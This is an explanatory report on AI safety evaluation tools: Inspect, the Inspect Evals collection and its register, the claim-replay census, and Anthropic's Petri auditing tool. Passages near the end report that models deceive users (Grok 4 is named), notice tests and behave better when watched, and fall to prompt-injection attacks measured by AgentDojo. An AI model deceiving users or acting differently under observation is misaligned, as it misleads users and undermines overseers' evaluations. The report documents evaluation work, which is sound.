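Michael Schmatz of UK AISI wrote that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had based its version of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, on the code in Inspect Evals. His statement appears in a 2025 funding appeal by Arcadia Impact, which maintained Inspect Evals at the time. Arcadia also received detailed feedback on the collection from two CAISI staff. It listed the research organisation RAND as another user but did not say what RAND ran.

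There is less evidence about other governments' use of Inspect. The AI Security Institute reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing tools, but doesn't name them. In 2024, Allaire said the contributors included other safety institutes and frontier labs, but he didn't name them either. Inspect Evals includes capture-the-flag exercises from Google DeepMind, but anyone could have adapted them, so they don't show that Google DeepMind uses the framework.

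Some organisations support Inspect without building on it. Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, lets the owner of a dataset register it as a benchmark by adding a file that specifies how to run the test. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* describes the file's format as based on Inspect's. This makes the benchmark easier to run on Inspect, but Hugging Face could drop the format without rebuilding its own systems, and would have much less to replace than METR would.

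The agent benchmarks Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro run on another framework, Harbor. Inspect users can run them through an adapter, according to Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Testers also have not settled on one way to publish results. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes scores scattered across papers, leaderboards and developers' reports in no common format. CAISI has adopted a data standard from a separate group, the EvalEval Coalition. Founders Pledge was explaining its grant to that group, so it had a reason to stress the problem. But CAISI would have had little need for another standard if Inspect's logs had already solved the problem.

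Inspect has therefore become a common choice among a few important safety testers, which is a narrower achievement than convergence across the field.

The number of contributors to Inspect rose from over 50 in November 2024 to over 240 by 18 June 2026, when AISI released the Playbook. These totals don't measure how many people use Inspect, since most users of a program never change its code. The totals also never fall, so they include people who left long ago. One developer, whose progress report appears on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, had 28 changes accepted into Inspect, including the function for editing scores. The totals count that developer and someone who corrected a spelling mistake equally.

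### What a framework leaves to each tester

The Engineering Playbook divides the institute's own testing system into five layers:

- Evaluate is the evaluation framework, Inspect.
- Isolate contains the code that models run, with stronger barriers for riskier work.
- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that the institute can audit the calls and control spending.
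- Run gives researchers a machine, data, computing power and a way to deploy applications.
- Scale provides enough computing power to host the largest models with published weights.

The institute has published only parts of this system as open-source code. Other testers can copy the design, but they have to supply much of the rest themselves, as METR did with its cloud platform.

These differences can affect scores even when two testers run the same task on the same version of Inspect. Suppose both give an agent an hour to repair a program. If one tester's servers are overloaded and each command takes twice as long, the agent will have time for fewer attempts and may fail a task it would have passed elsewhere.

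### The upkeep of Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a set of examples for users of the framework, according to its *About the Register*. UK AISI created it with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, and from January 2025 paid Arcadia to manage it. By July 2025 it held more than 70 evaluations, and at a machine learning workshop three of its maintainers presented a study of their first eight months on the project. Abbas and colleagues were assessing their own project but were frank about its problems.

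Volunteers adapted many of the benchmarks in five-week programmes, with one manager for every five to ten engineers. Each volunteer first wrote a plan for how the evaluation would work and how to verify it. Volunteers then checked each other's code in pairs. Automated tests checked for programming errors, and reviewers read logs to confirm that a frontier model or a person could complete the tasks. The log review catches faults such as a broken tool that would make every model fail.

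To check that an adapted benchmark gave the right results, contributors ran a frontier model on it and compared the score with the original. They had to investigate any gap of more than 5%. Such gaps were fairly common because details such as the temperature or the exact model endpoint were often unpublished. Contributors ran the whole benchmark when they could, but they often used a random subset to save money, with a limit of $100 or 10–20% of the data.

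A small subset makes the 5% rule unreliable. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% and the volunteer has copied the benchmark perfectly. On 100 questions drawn at random from a large benchmark, the score will still differ from 70% by more than five percentage points nearly a quarter of the time. A faulty copy can also pass by luck. The study does not report how many of the evaluations met the standard.

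Abbas and colleagues also describe a method for deciding how often to repeat each question. A tester runs a model ten times on 100 random questions and measures two kinds of variation. The first, E[σ²], is how much the score on a single question varies from run to run, averaged over all the questions. The second, Var(x̄), is how much the average scores of different questions vary. The tester then chooses a number of repeats, K, such that

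E[σ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

where ≪ means "is much smaller than". For example, suppose E[σ²] is 0.05 and Var(x̄) is 0.16. On a 100-question test, the standard error is √((0.16 + 0.05/K) / 100). That comes to 4.6 percentage points with one run and 4.1 with five. It can't fall below 4.0 however many times the tester repeats the questions. Beyond a few repeats, money is better spent on new questions.

The study's preferred way to compare two models is a paired comparison, which uses the difference between their scores on each question. Suppose model A answers 140 of 200 questions correctly and model B answers 148. If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for B's lead runs from about −5 to 13 percentage points, so B may be no better. But if the models differ on only 12 questions, with B right on ten and A right on two, the paired comparison gives an interval of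 about 0.7 to 7.3 points, which is good evidence that B is better. This method requires each model's result on every question, so it can be used with Inspect's logs but not with a leaderboard that gives only average scores.

Two months after the study appeared, six UK AISI staff and two from CAISI told Arcadia about problems that remained. Users who didn't trust an evaluation had to check it themselves, which duplicated the work that sharing should have saved. Some evaluations crashed, while others kept running with badly configured tools and produced wrong scores without any warning. When a Hugging Face software library moved to version 4.0.0, some evaluations stopped working. Arcadia published this feedback in its request for money to fix the problems, so it had a reason to emphasise them. In the same document, Joe Skinner, a UK AISI researcher, credited the collection with keeping his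 experiments consistent.

### The move to a register

By 2026 the collection had grown to more than 120 evaluations, and the maintainers concluded they could no longer keep them all in one package. One evaluation might need an old version of a library while another needed the new one. Full quality checks on every submission also slowed contributors down.

Since 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals has listed new evaluations in a register, while their code stays in the authors' own repositories. Each entry points to one saved version of the code, so an author's later changes can't silently alter the test. Automated checks confirm that this version exists. Claude then reviews significant submissions for security risks and checks whether the code matches its description. Existing evaluations stay in the Inspect Evals package.

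The register makes it easier to share a test and to specify which version someone ran, though a saved version is useful only while its author keeps the repository online. Inspect Evals also no longer requires new entries to meet its standards for validity and scoring. Instead, the maintainers plan to show how far each entry meets them and let users decide how much that matters. This leaves users to do more of the checking that UK AISI and CAISI staff had complained about.

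After the move, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still invited the community to submit bug fixes. By 23 November 2026, the maintainers, now at a London nonprofit called Generality Labs, accepted code only from contributors they had approved in advance. They gave no reason in the notice announcing the restriction. Anyone else can still report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it. The logs should make reports easier to verify, but fewer people can now fix the code directly.

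### Running a test and replaying a claim

Suppose a paper reported last year that model A beat model B on the capitals test. A reader who runs the same code today will collect new answers, perhaps from updated models. If B wins this time, the reader still won't know whether the paper was wrong. To check the paper's claim, the reader needs the original answers and the rules that turned them into a ranking. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, call this kind of check "claim replay".

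In August 2026, Qin and Tong tried to replay published claims for one fixed version of Inspect Evals. They started with 129 evaluations and excluded five, four because they relied on outside files whose versions weren't fixed and one because the researchers had already audited it. For each of the remaining 124, they searched the code, the benchmark's paper and the public material linked from them. They looked for the original results, tied to particular models and a particular version of the test, and enough detail about scoring and missing answers to recompute the claim.

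They found enough for 14 of the 124 evaluations, or 11%. The other 110 stopped at some missing item. Seven of those belonged to a random sample of ten that the researchers studied separately. They classified the remaining 103 by the main obstacle:

| Obstacle | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| The source or results couldn't be tied together | 47 |
| No set of outputs for comparing systems on the same questions | 35 |
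| Records of a judge model's decisions missing | 9 |
| Other problems, such as unclear targets or missing answers | 12 |

Many of the 110 benchmarks might be reproducible, in the sense that a new run could closely match the published score even though the original answers are lost. The census doesn't show that the benchmarks are broken or that their scores would change if someone ran them again. The researchers searched only public material in specified places, so the evidence may exist elsewhere. They also studied one version of one collection, so the 11% isn't an estimate for AI benchmarks in general.

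Inspect's logs can already record most of what the researchers needed, but Qin and Tong point out that people haven't necessarily kept or published them. Even a published log would leave some questions unanswered, such as which of several scoring rules supported the claim.

One of the 14 replayable cases compares an Inspect reproduction of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a benchmark of 4,520 reasoning questions in 23 tasks, with the original result. GPT-4o answered 22.3% of the questions correctly in the original paper and 21.5% in the Inspect version, a gap small enough to be chance. But the benchmark's own scoring rule is an adjusted harmonic mean, which gives heavy weight to the tasks a model does worst on. By that rule, GPT-4o did better on Inspect, scoring 7.9% compared with 6.0% in the paper.

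The scoring rule can also change how models rank, even when the recorded answers stay the same. AgentDojo, the evaluation Qin and Tong had already audited, measures how often attacks on an agent succeed. Under the published rule, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini. Another rule, which also considers whether the agent did its assigned work, gave 32.0% for Gemini 2.0 and 19.7% for GPT-4o-mini, making GPT-4o-mini the safer of the two. Claude 3.5 was safest under both rules. Qin and Tong considered the second rule open to dispute and left it out of their main analysis.

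### Petri and the question of neutrality

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to test models for behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. Each test uses three models. The tester gives the auditor model a short description of a scenario, such as a conflict between professional duties and ethics. The auditor plays the user and simulates any tools the scenario needs. The target model responds over several turns without being told that the situation is artificial. A judge model then reads the whole transcript and scores it for traits such as deception.

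In a comparison for Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each put every target through 181 scenarios. Three judges each scored the resulting 362 transcripts per target, giving 1,086 sets of scores. Anthropic warned that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many of the chosen scenarios could provoke each behaviour.

Small changes to a scenario also affect results. Models sometimes recognise a test and may behave better because of it. To make its tests more realistic, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that sent implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes led Claude models to show signs of noticing the test less often, by a median of 47%. But they also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them. Those models took fewer drastic actions on their own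 initiative, which could be mistaken for an improvement in their character.

Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the strongest results in the comparison, while xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. A rival could reasonably ask whether Anthropic had designed a test that suited its own models. Anthropic's use of judges from three companies partly answered that concern. In May 2026 the company went further and transferred Petri to Meridian Labs for the sake of neutrality. Mitchell (2026) reported the transfer on 8 May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic compared the transfer to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, to the Linux Foundation.

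The transfer means no AI company now directs Petri's development. Whether that makes Petri neutral depends partly on who funds Meridian, who sits on its board and how it settles disagreements about scenarios. Anthropic didn't address these matters in its announcement. A donor can influence a nonprofit by paying for some projects and not others. Meridian also works closely with UK AISI, which tests models for a government with its own interests in AI.

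Inspect Evals depends heavily on one funder, UK AISI. In 2025, Arcadia asked UK AISI to increase the project's staffing from 1.5 full-time posts to three. Staffing instead fell to 1.2 posts because of budget limits and a new tax requirement, and Arcadia sought $50,000 from other donors to keep up with repairs and reviews. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, contributed $10,000 from a grant budget he controlled and argued that a large funder should provide far more. One of the project's engineers was also going to do contract work for Anthropic. The people who build, fund and use these tools are closely connected, though none of this is evidence of bias.

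Petri also needs capable models as auditor and judge, and many of the best ones come from the companies whose models it tests. If a judge scores its own developer's models leniently, moving the code to a nonprofit won't correct that. Users can choose judges from several companies and write their own scenarios, as they could when Anthropic owned the project. UK AISI used a version of Petri to build its own evaluations before Anthropic released the tool.
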